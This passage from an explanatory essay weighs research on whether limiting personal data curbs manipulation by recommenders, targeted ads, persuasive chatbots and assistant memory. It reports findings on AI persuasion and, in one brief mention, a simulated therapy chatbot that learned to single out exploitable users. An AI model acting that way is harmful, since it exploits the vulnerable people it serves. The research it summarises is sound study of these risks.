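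The case for this approach is strong. It judges a recommendation by its effect on the user's tastes, so it also covers steering that needs no personal data, such as the fixed script above. The recommender can still use what it knows about users to help them, so the shopping assistant would keep the customer's shoe size. However, the method needs detailed histories to estimate what each person's tastes were and how they will change. A company that can predict these changes could also use its predictions to manipulate people very effectively if it ever dropped the penalty.

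### Who decides which changes are bad

The harder problem is deciding which changes in taste are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as coming to love opera through good recommendations. Random recommendations are not a neutral standard either. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a random feed would polarize partisans by showing them opposing articles a third of the time, and the penalty would treat that polarization as natural.

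Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that only users can settle the question, because people have preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed his taste would benefit him. The same recommender would wrong someone who watches a show as a guilty pleasure and wants to stop. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users before changing their tastes, but concede that a system could respond by trying to change users' preferences about those tastes.

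*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring each recommendation as if the user's tastes had developed the way they would have under some default action, which avoids having to rank tastes. Changing the user's tastes then doesn't raise the system's score, so it has no incentive to try. It may still change them by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental changes rarely do harm. The method also needs estimates that experiments alone cannot supply, except for effects one step ahead.

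Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing. A cap on what the system knows about each user does not require anyone to judge a change in taste. Someone still has to decide which data to withhold, but a regulator can write that down more easily than a theory of good and bad preferences.

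### A shop that knows which products look better than they are

Economists have studied a related problem in which the platform exploits what a customer believes about its products. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models one platform and one customer. The platform offers her one product at a time and sets the price. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0, but she can only learn whether a product is good by using it. A bad product eventually produces bad news, but if it is "glossy", something about it hides the bad news for a while. Mobile games with impressive graphics and easy early wins are an example. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

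The platform charges exactly what the customer expects a product to be worth, so she gains if the product is better than she believes and loses if it is worse. Without big data, the platform knows no more than she does and offers the product she rates highest until bad news arrives. With big data, it learns from the behaviour of similar customers which products are glossy. The customer does not realise this, so she infers nothing from which products it offers.

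Suppose she gives each of two gadgets a 60 per cent chance of being good and knows that half of all bad gadgets are glossy. The platform knows that the first is glossy, and therefore bad, and that the second is not glossy. The second then has a 75 per cent chance of being good (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5)).

If gloss wears off within days, bad news would soon end sales of the first gadget, so the platform offers the second. The customer pays 0.60 for something worth 0.75 on average, so the platform's data have helped her. If gloss lasts for years, the platform does better by offering the first gadget. Because no bad news comes, her confidence rises from 60 towards 75 per cent, and the price rises with it, even though the product is worth nothing.

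Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The customer gains if gloss is short-lived enough and loses if it is long-lived enough, while the platform's profit rises in both cases. When the customer loses, a larger range of products makes things worse if the range is already large and the customer has little idea which products are better. In the example, each gadget has a one-in-five chance of being glossy, so a shop with two gadgets has at least one glossy gadget 36 per cent of the time, and a shop with ten has at least one 89 per cent of the time.

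The harm also depends on the customer not knowing what the platform knows about gloss. If she knew, she could treat any offer other than her favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues list transparency as a possible remedy, alongside more competition and limits on data collection. But in *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an earlier summary from the Brookings Institution, they doubted that information would change customers' behaviour much and found it unclear how regulators could write rules without access to the platform's data.

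### How much of the harm needs data about the individual

The platform in this model gets its advantage from records of other people, so it needs only enough data on the customer to tell which group she resembles. If a slick game fools everyone equally, the platform does not need even that, and a cap on her data would leave the game as profitable as before.

A cap would matter more where gloss depends on the person. Makhdoumi, one of the economists, gave impulse buying as an example in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*. A gadget that only impulse buyers overrate is worth pushing only to them, so the platform has to find them or a group in which they are common. A stricter rule could stop the platform from keeping behavioural records on anyone. This would make it harder to learn which products are glossy, though total returns per product might still reveal much of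 the same information. The rule would also prevent the platform from steering customers away from products whose gloss soon wears off.

Simulated users' tastes can also change without any personalization. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 film viewers whose recommender offered only action and horror, which required no information about the viewers. After about 20 pages of recommendations, they rated those genres higher and very different genres lower. This is weak evidence about real viewers, because the language models may be repeating what they have read about how people behave.

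Better evidence on group size comes from D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They measured how 432 Americans chose among news articles and used the results to simulate a ranking that moves popular articles up. One setting controlled how separate the rankings for the left, the centre and the right were, from one shared list to three independent lists. Another controlled how much extra weight a like or share carried. Making the rankings more separate or giving likes and shares more weight made the articles people clicked more extreme and widened the gap between left and right. Separating the rankings had the stronger effect on that gap.

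The researchers then tested the ranking with 1,534 people, comparing one shared list that counted only clicks with three separate lists that strongly rewarded likes and shares. Under the second arrangement, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, with most of the increase replacing clicks on centrist news. Because the number of lists and the reward for likes and shares changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also measured clicks, not opinions, and experiments on real feeds have found limited short-run effects on attitudes.

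Dividing users into three groups is about as coarse as personalization gets. On a national platform, each group would contain millions of people, so it would meet any minimum size a regulator might choose. The shared list did much better, with centrist articles near the top, but it protected people by ending personalization altogether. Even with the shared list, simulated users read more extreme articles when likes and shares counted heavily, because people with strong views like and share more.

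Partly reducing personalization may cause other problems. In the simulation in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), moderate personalization drew users towards a few dominant patterns of interest and made socially connected users more alike, while very strong personalization sent each user in a separate direction. Neither this simulation nor D'Ignazi and colleagues' ranking includes a recommender that plans ahead, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's does. Researchers could test a cap on user information directly by training such a recommender several times, each time with less information about its users, and measuring how much it still steered them.

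## Targeted messages and how much personal detail they need

D'Ignazi and colleagues changed what people clicked on by sorting them into just three groups. Advertisers and political campaigns have long hoped to do better with microtargeting, which means choosing each person's message based on several of their attributes. Serving people in large cohorts would remove most of the gain from targeting if that gain keeps growing with every added detail, but very little of it if the gain levels off after one or two facts that everyone in a cohort shares.

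The evidence in this section comes from fixed messages, such as ads and short texts, which stay the same however the reader reacts.

### Ads matched to personality

For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used a database of users' Likes and personality-test scores to identify which Likes went with which traits. Liking "Stargate", for example, pointed to introversion.

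The first campaign sold beauty products to women, with some ads designed for extraverts and others for introverts. The second promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Both campaigns showed each type of ad to both personality groups.

| Campaign | Audience | Saw the matching ads | Saw the other ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products (purchases per 100,000 people) | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
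| | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app (installs per 1,000 people) | Low openness | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| | High openness | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Women who saw ads that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. But a company under an information cap would not have to show people the wrong ads. It would show everyone whichever ads did best overall, so what it would lose is

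gain = Σᵢ wᵢ · maxₘ r(m, i) − maxₘ Σᵢ wᵢ · r(m, i),

where wᵢ is the share of people in group i and r(m, i) is that group's response to message m. In the first term each group gets its own best message, and in the second everyone gets the same one.

With two groups of equal size, the beauty retailer would get 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people by matching its ads to each group and 13.6 by showing everyone the introverted ads. The gain is 11 per cent rather than 54, and it comes entirely from extraverts, who made 117 purchases after the extraverted ads and 90 after the introverted ones. Chance could explain a gap of that size. For the crossword app the gain is zero, because the ads for conventional people did at least as well as the other ads with both groups.

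In the third campaign, a company was already advertising a puzzle game to people who liked similar games. Matz and colleagues worked out that this audience was introverted on average and wrote one new text for all of them, offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. People who saw it installed the game about 1.2 times as often as those who saw the company's usual text about intense action. A cohort rule would have allowed this campaign unchanged.

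The researchers considered their results a conservative estimate because they used only one Like per person instead of a full history. They did not test whether using a full history would work better.

### Who actually saw the ads

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that these were not properly randomized experiments. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's system then selects which members see each ad, favouring those predicted to respond. The people who saw one ad may therefore have differed from those who saw another. In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her colleagues agreed that this can distort field studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

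Later work has strengthened the general objection. *The A-B Test Deception* explains how platforms show each ad to a different mix of users, so a test that compares two ads also compares two audiences. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a demonstration of this in a real campaign. It still recommends the platforms' tests to advertisers who only want to know which ad will do best under the same settings.

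The objection also weakens the evidence that one Like is enough. Facebook had far more data than one Like on each person when it chose who would see the ads, and some of the measured effect may have come from that extra data. A cap on output would have stopped Facebook from using that data.

### One attribute or several

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assign the messages themselves. Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a large one in 2022, which MIT News describes in *Study*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or read only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw the best ad overall, a random ad, or the ad predicted to work best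 on them based on one to four of their characteristics. A control group again saw no ad.

Choosing each person's ad by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. Using more attributes brought no further gain. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

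There are two possible explanations for the lack of gain from further attributes. People who share a party may mostly respond best to the same ads, or they may differ but the researchers had too little data to find out how. Four yes-or-no attributes divide people into 16 groups. If each policy had 20 ads, 23,000 participants across two policies would leave about 36 people per ad in each group, which is far too few to identify the best ad.

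The second reading matters because some companies have much more data. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a platform selling widgets has data on who buys them and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns whom it has persuaded. The gain from adding personal attributes may therefore level off after one attribute for a campaign, but after more than one for a shop.

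### Messages written for each reader

A language model can write a new message for every reader, while a campaign with a fixed stock of ads has a limited number of versions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested such messages on 8,587 Americans and four political issues. Participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words using one, three, five, seven or nine of these attributes. Others received a generic message, a message tailored to false attributes or no message.

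GPT-4's generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points on average, its correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and its wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant. Each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that rate, messages tailored to nine attributes would move opinion about one point more than messages tailored to one, and the data are compatible with a difference more than twice as large. The experiment therefore leaves room for a moderate benefit from detail, although the generic messages still had a larger average effect than the tailored ones.

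Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and had worked from simple demographics instead of psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point, and their own data support it. Readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to think the message would suit someone somewhat like them. They rejected the second, arguing that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can actually obtain this information. They added that they had measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies their critics cited.

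In the first experiments of one of those studies, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), people said which of two ChatGPT-written iPhone ads they found more effective. More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, which is evidence more of taste than of persuasion. In a stricter, preregistered experiment, 320 people each rated one iPhone ad and one political speech. They rated matching messages as more effective, but they were not willing to pay or donate significantly more.

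In the study's final experiment, ChatGPT received only each person's most unusual trait. The researchers had tried giving it fuller profiles, but it tended to tack the traits on one after another instead of combining them. So the evidence that psychological targeting works, which Teeny and Matz set against the null result, is also largely evidence about single traits.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, likewise matched political ads to openness alone. They estimated that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, which could decide a close election. This estimate, too, relies on how persuasive people said the ads were. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that the effect of matching is much smaller than the differences between ads and between people.

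Telling people about the targeting seems to do little to reduce its effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that ads matched to readers' openness kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about them. Matz and colleagues found a similar result when they disclosed that an AI had tailored the ads to personality. If warnings fail, the case for limiting the data is stronger, provided that the limit removes the advantage.

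### Newer experiments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gave GPT-4 fuller profiles, with income, religion, marital status, home city and political views. Its messages moved opinions on immigration and school teaching by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points among about 3,700 people across two experiments. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

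The researchers also had a model summarize the main argument of each message. The summaries of tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, so GPT-4 had mainly changed the presentation and kept the arguments. This helped the researchers isolate customization, but it also means they did not test what happens when a reader gets a different argument because of who she is.

The clearest recent gain from personalizing messages is in charitable donations. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six posts from cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Personalized posts were written for the reader's cluster, one of 24 defined by age band (three in all), gender, left or right politics, and whether the person was religious. Wrongly personalized posts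 were written for a contrasting cluster. For example, an older, right-wing, religious man would see posts written for young, left-wing, non-religious women.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalized posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, each personalized post averaged 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for a generic post and 11.0 per cent for a wrongly personalized one. The second experiment reused the AI posts but had new human writers, who wrote personalized posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The gain in donations did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so better human writing does not clearly explain the gain.

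The gain of nearly 25% is small in absolute terms, at about a quarter of a cent per post. The charities also competed for the same ten cents, so the result partly reflects which charity people chose, and a charity asking alone might gain less.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by AI and human writers. In the first experiment, both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, and 400 participants chose the AI's ads 51.1 per cent of the time. In the second, both used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as expert authority or a product's popularity, and 800 participants preferred the AI's ads 59.1 per cent of the time. The researchers did not compare personalized ads with generic ones, and only the second experiment used images, so the results cannot show whether personalized or generic ads persuade more. They do show that a model can beat human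 advertisers without any personal data, and a cap on that data would not change this.

### What a cohort of one or two attributes leaves in place

Almost every campaign described here could run under a rule that sets a minimum cohort size. Even with Caffier and colleagues' 24 clusters, identifying a person's cluster takes at most 4.6 bits, and an average cluster would contain about 11 million American adults. A minimum of a million people would not have reduced the gain in that study. Nor would it reduce the effect of generic messages, which was the largest effect in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment.

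A campaign's effect on real turnout can also depend on a single attribute of the voter. Aggarwal et al. (2023) measured how a large digital campaign against Donald Trump affected turnout in the 2020 presidential election. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among voters modelled as leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those modelled as leaning towards Trump.

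Matz and colleagues warned that casinos could aim ads at people with traits associated with pathological gambling. A cohort defined by such a trait would leave its members exposed to such ads, however large the cohort was. A Like could also serve as a proxy for the trait, much as a favourite colour did for gullibility in the chatbot experiment.

Adding noise to the attribute could work better than enlarging the group, because a mismatched message often does worse than a generic one. In the beauty campaign, mismatched ads brought 9.8 purchases per 100,000 people, against 15.1 for matched ads and 13.6 for the introverted ads shown to everyone. If more than about 28 per cent of the labels were wrong, the retailer would sell more by showing everyone the introverted ads. Under local differential privacy, a phone could report its owner's label truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise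 report the opposite. At ε = 1 it would be wrong 27 per cent of the time, so the retailer would gain almost nothing from targeting. This protection would weaken if the retailer could combine many noisy labels about the same woman.

The language models that wrote messages for these experiments are now much weaker than the best available. Hackenburg and Margetts thought that stronger models might use personal data more effectively, and that the data might also help more in a conversation, where the model can change its argument after each reply. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Teeny says that AI could let a company write to one person as precisely as a salesperson who knew everything about them.

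## Chatbot persuasion trials with and without personal data

Only a few trials have tested whether personal data make a chatbot more persuasive in conversation, by giving some chatbots data about the person they are talking to and withholding it from others. The difference in how much people's views change is an estimate of how much persuasion a cap on such data would remove. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization, and most research in the field showed people a single message rather than a conversation.

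### Three ways of supplying personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trial. In three experiments, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

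The researchers supplied personal data in three ways:

- Instructions. The model's instructions included the participant's opening score and written reasons for it.
- Further training. The researchers trained models on earlier persuasive conversations. About half of these came with the score, the reasons and nine more facts, such as the participant's age, party and trust in AI.
- Choosing among replies. A second model, which the researchers had trained to predict what would persuade, saw all of these data and picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

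Without personal data, the conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The share of the personalized effect that a cap would remove is therefore

0.43 / (8.5 + 0.43) ≈ 4.8 per cent,

or between 2.5 and 7 per cent at the two ends of the interval. A chatbot that lost its data on users would keep about 95 per cent of its influence on their opinions.

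No method gained a full point. The largest gains, of about 0.9 points, came when the second model chose among the replies of open models, and the personal data accounted for roughly a tenth of the effect in those cases. These estimates are imprecise, and the true gains could be twice as large. They deserve some attention because choosing the reply expected to work best on each person is close to what a company would do if it optimized for a response. But the same method gained only 0.35 points with the commercial models in the last experiment, a difference that chance could explain.

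Other changes to the chatbot made much more difference.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Supplying personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose among an open model's replies | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

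The last two rows are effects of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. None of the last four changes requires knowing anything about the user. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Many of these claims were false, and a cap on user data would not change that. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

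Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization can make a message more persuasive only if different people respond to different arguments. Their result suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments on political issues.

### The 81 per cent figure

An earlier trial seems to contradict this. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to argue on a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

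The researchers compared every kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2 per cent figure therefore combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having data. Estimating the effect of a cap on personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with data to GPT-4 without it. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the data raised the odds by about 49 per cent.

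The original paper called this difference statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the data may have made no difference. The researchers now advise caution in crediting personalization for GPT-4's success. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still wrongly cited 81.2 per cent as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and described a consensus that personalization is decisive.

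With the correct comparison, the two trials may not conflict. Judging from the larger trial's margins of error, participants' final ratings varied by roughly 16 points after accounting for their starting views. A gain of 0.43 points would then correspond to about 5 per cent higher odds, which is within Salvi and colleagues' interval. Their trial had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to distinguish a 5 per cent gain in odds from a 50 per cent gain.

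The effect may also have actually been larger in the debates. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote in almost the same style with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise suggests that results on personalization conflict because studies use personal data in different ways.

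### Voters in Poland

In one election experiment from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations moved support by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later.

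This experiment had no version without personalization. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the evidence about which strategies worked, including personalized replies, was only correlational. The published paper includes a randomized test from Poland's 2025 presidential election. Some participants in that test talked to a chatbot that did not personalize its arguments.

Removing personalization did not significantly change whom people said they would vote for, but it did change how likely supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, said they were to vote. The standard chatbot raised that likelihood by 4.4 points when it argued for him. Without personalization, the effect was 5.2 points lower, enough to eliminate it, although the interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 9.4 points. Among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki, even the standard chatbot had no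 clear effect on how likely they said they were to vote.

This is weak evidence that personal data matter for turnout. Among the same voters, the effect was also 6.0 points smaller when the chatbot argued in non-specific terms and about 3.6 points smaller when it avoided facts, though chance could explain the second drop. Since three quite different changes all seem to remove most or all of the effect, the simplest explanation is that it was unusually high in the standard group by chance. The typical Trzaskowski supporter had also put their likelihood of voting at 100 per cent before the conversation, which left little room for any chatbot to raise it.

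### Heart rate and pupil size

A small study of physiological data found a much larger effect. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and argue with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they chose themselves. Sensors in the headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings at each turn and was told to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. Participants did not learn that the chatbot was given their readings until after the first two of their four conversations.

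While the sensing was secret, it raised the chatbot's average persuasiveness rating from 2.3 to 3.8 out of 7. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing. That is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100 (interval 1 to 18), or about 20 times the gain from personal data in the *Science* trial.

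The sensing may not explain the whole effect. When Wei and colleagues switched it off, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt, which might have made the chatbot more persuasive on their own. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more assertions, and these changes might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly every reply when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15 per cent with instructions alone and in 3 per cent with signals alone. The model evidently needed both to adapt, but the researchers did not test whether the instructions alone would have persuaded people as well.

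If the effect is real, limiting stored records would not prevent it, because the readings describe the person at that moment and the chatbot can use them immediately. A cap would have to keep them out of the model's input. Telling people about the sensing may not be enough. After the researchers disclosed it, the chatbot's advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but how far people's opinions moved did not clearly change. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also have affected these results.

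### What people reveal by talking

In all of these trials, the chatbots without personal data still received everything the participants said. The 0.43 points are therefore the effect of adding a file on the user when the chatbot is already responding to what that user says. This is the right figure for judging a cap on stored data, but a chatbot can also learn a good deal about a user from the conversation itself. In a dialogue from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive chatbots, a client complained that protests block traffic and bother friends. The model inferred that practical considerations would work better than abstract principles, changed its argument accordingly, and got the client to reconsider.

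The *Science* trial puts an upper limit on the effect of such adaptation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5, conversation added 3.6 points to the 6.9 from a fixed message. If that whole advantage came from adapting to the participant, requiring the model to give everyone the same text would remove 3.6 of 10.5 points, or about a third.

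The true share is probably well below a third. A nine-minute conversation also holds people's attention for longer and has room for more facts than a short message. Telling the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing worked 1.5 points worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. In much smaller experiments, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

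The advantage of conversation also faded. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment still differed from the control group by 3.2 points, and people who had read its fixed message differed by 3.0. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the two effects are equal, but they suggest that much of the lasting effect comes from arguments that would suit anyone.

A cap that covered only stored data would thus remove about 5 per cent of a chatbot's immediate effect on political opinions. If the cap also stopped the chatbot from responding to what people say, the reduction would be at most about a third, but few companies would accept this because responding to users is a chatbot's basic function.

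### Small groups inside a large average

The average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personal data moved everyone 0.43 points further, or that it moved 2 per cent of people 21.5 points further and made no difference to the rest. In the therapy chatbot simulation, 2 per cent of users were exploitable, and the chatbot learned to single them out. The trial could miss a large effect on a still smaller group. If one person in 300 moved 30 points further, the average would rise by 0.1 points, which is less than the trial's margin of error.

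The trials were also poorly suited to finding such people. Their chatbots argued about policies and candidates, and did not try to exploit debts, loneliness or addiction. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), whereas manipulation is often covert.

The chatbots also had little personal data to work with. Eleven survey answers contain far less information about a person than years of purchases and messages, and none of the chatbots had dealt with the same person for months and learned what worked. Salvi and colleagues expect that data on personality and moral values would produce stronger effects, but did not test this. More data may not help much, since the experiments with fixed messages found little gain from adding attributes beyond the first. Still, a nine-minute conversation with a stranger is weak evidence of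 what an assistant could do with a year of contact.

### Opinions and actions

Most of these results concern people's stated opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. After a conversation with a chatbot, adults in the UK could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

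The chatbots that changed opinions most were different from those that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The instruction to supply facts gives clearer evidence that the two effects differ, because it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

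The researchers conclude that studies comparing personalized with generic messages need to measure behaviour. They did not vary personal data, so the 5 per cent estimate applies only to opinions, and the figure for actions could be higher or lower. The best hint comes from Caffier and colleagues' tests of fixed charity appeals, in which personalization raised real donations in only one of two experiments.

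Personal data could also help a campaign decide whom to talk to. None of these trials tested this, because the researchers chose the participants. The petition study suggests it could be valuable, since its chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition but won signatures mainly from those who already did. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore do best to talk to sympathizers. To find them, it needs one fact about each person, which could come from knowing that the person belongs to a particular cohort of a million people.

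## AI assistants that remember their users

Everyday AI assistants now save information about users from one conversation to the next, so they build up the long personal record that the chatbots in the persuasion trials lacked. They also have settings that restrict this record, which are the closest thing to an information cap that most people can turn on themselves.

### How memory works

A language model has no information about a user's earlier chats unless the product includes some in its input. Assistants with memory keep a list of facts or a written summary about the user, or search old chats for passages relevant to the new question. They add this text to the user's message before the model processes it. If the tired customer asks what to buy for her kitchen, the model might also receive a note that she sleeps badly and shops at night.

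ChatGPT's memory feature started in April 2024 with "saved memories", single facts that the model wrote down during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer method, in which a background process reads many past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. For example, the process changes a note about a trip to Singapore to the past tense once the trip is over. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT to a system built on this process. In one of the company's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for a flash set-up. With memory, ChatGPT names the part that fits the photographer's camera instead of giving a general checklist.

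Claude saves separate topics as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and memory is on by default for its consumer plans. Google's Gemini can look things up in a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history if the user connects those apps. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a person's emails and photos far exceed what the model can read at once, so the system picks out what seems relevant to each question. Google does not offer this feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

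### Who decides what to keep

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Fifteen of them had no saved memories, and the other 65 had an average of about 32 each. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". They found such words in 84 messages, so ChatGPT had saved about 96 per cent of the memories without a detectable request.

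A keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share may be a little lower. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They allowed for misspellings and searched in several languages, and still classed more than 95 per cent of memories as unrequested. Both datasets predate the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which depends even less on explicit requests, so the share is unlikely to have fallen.

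Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the memories. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly when making major career decisions. But the category covers preferences, plans and knowledge as well as emotions, and would include a wish to learn Italian, so the figure doesn't measure how many memories contain something a manipulator could use. Health information is a narrower category, and 35 per cent of participants had some in memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to save it unless asked. GPT-4o labelled the memories, and in a sample its labels for personal data matched the researchers' 74 per cent of the time.

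Memory can also make a passing problem look permanent. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to summarise temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. For example, someone who complained about one bad week of sleep could be recorded as having insomnia. The assistant may then keep treating that person as vulnerable long after the bad week has passed.

### Memory and advertising

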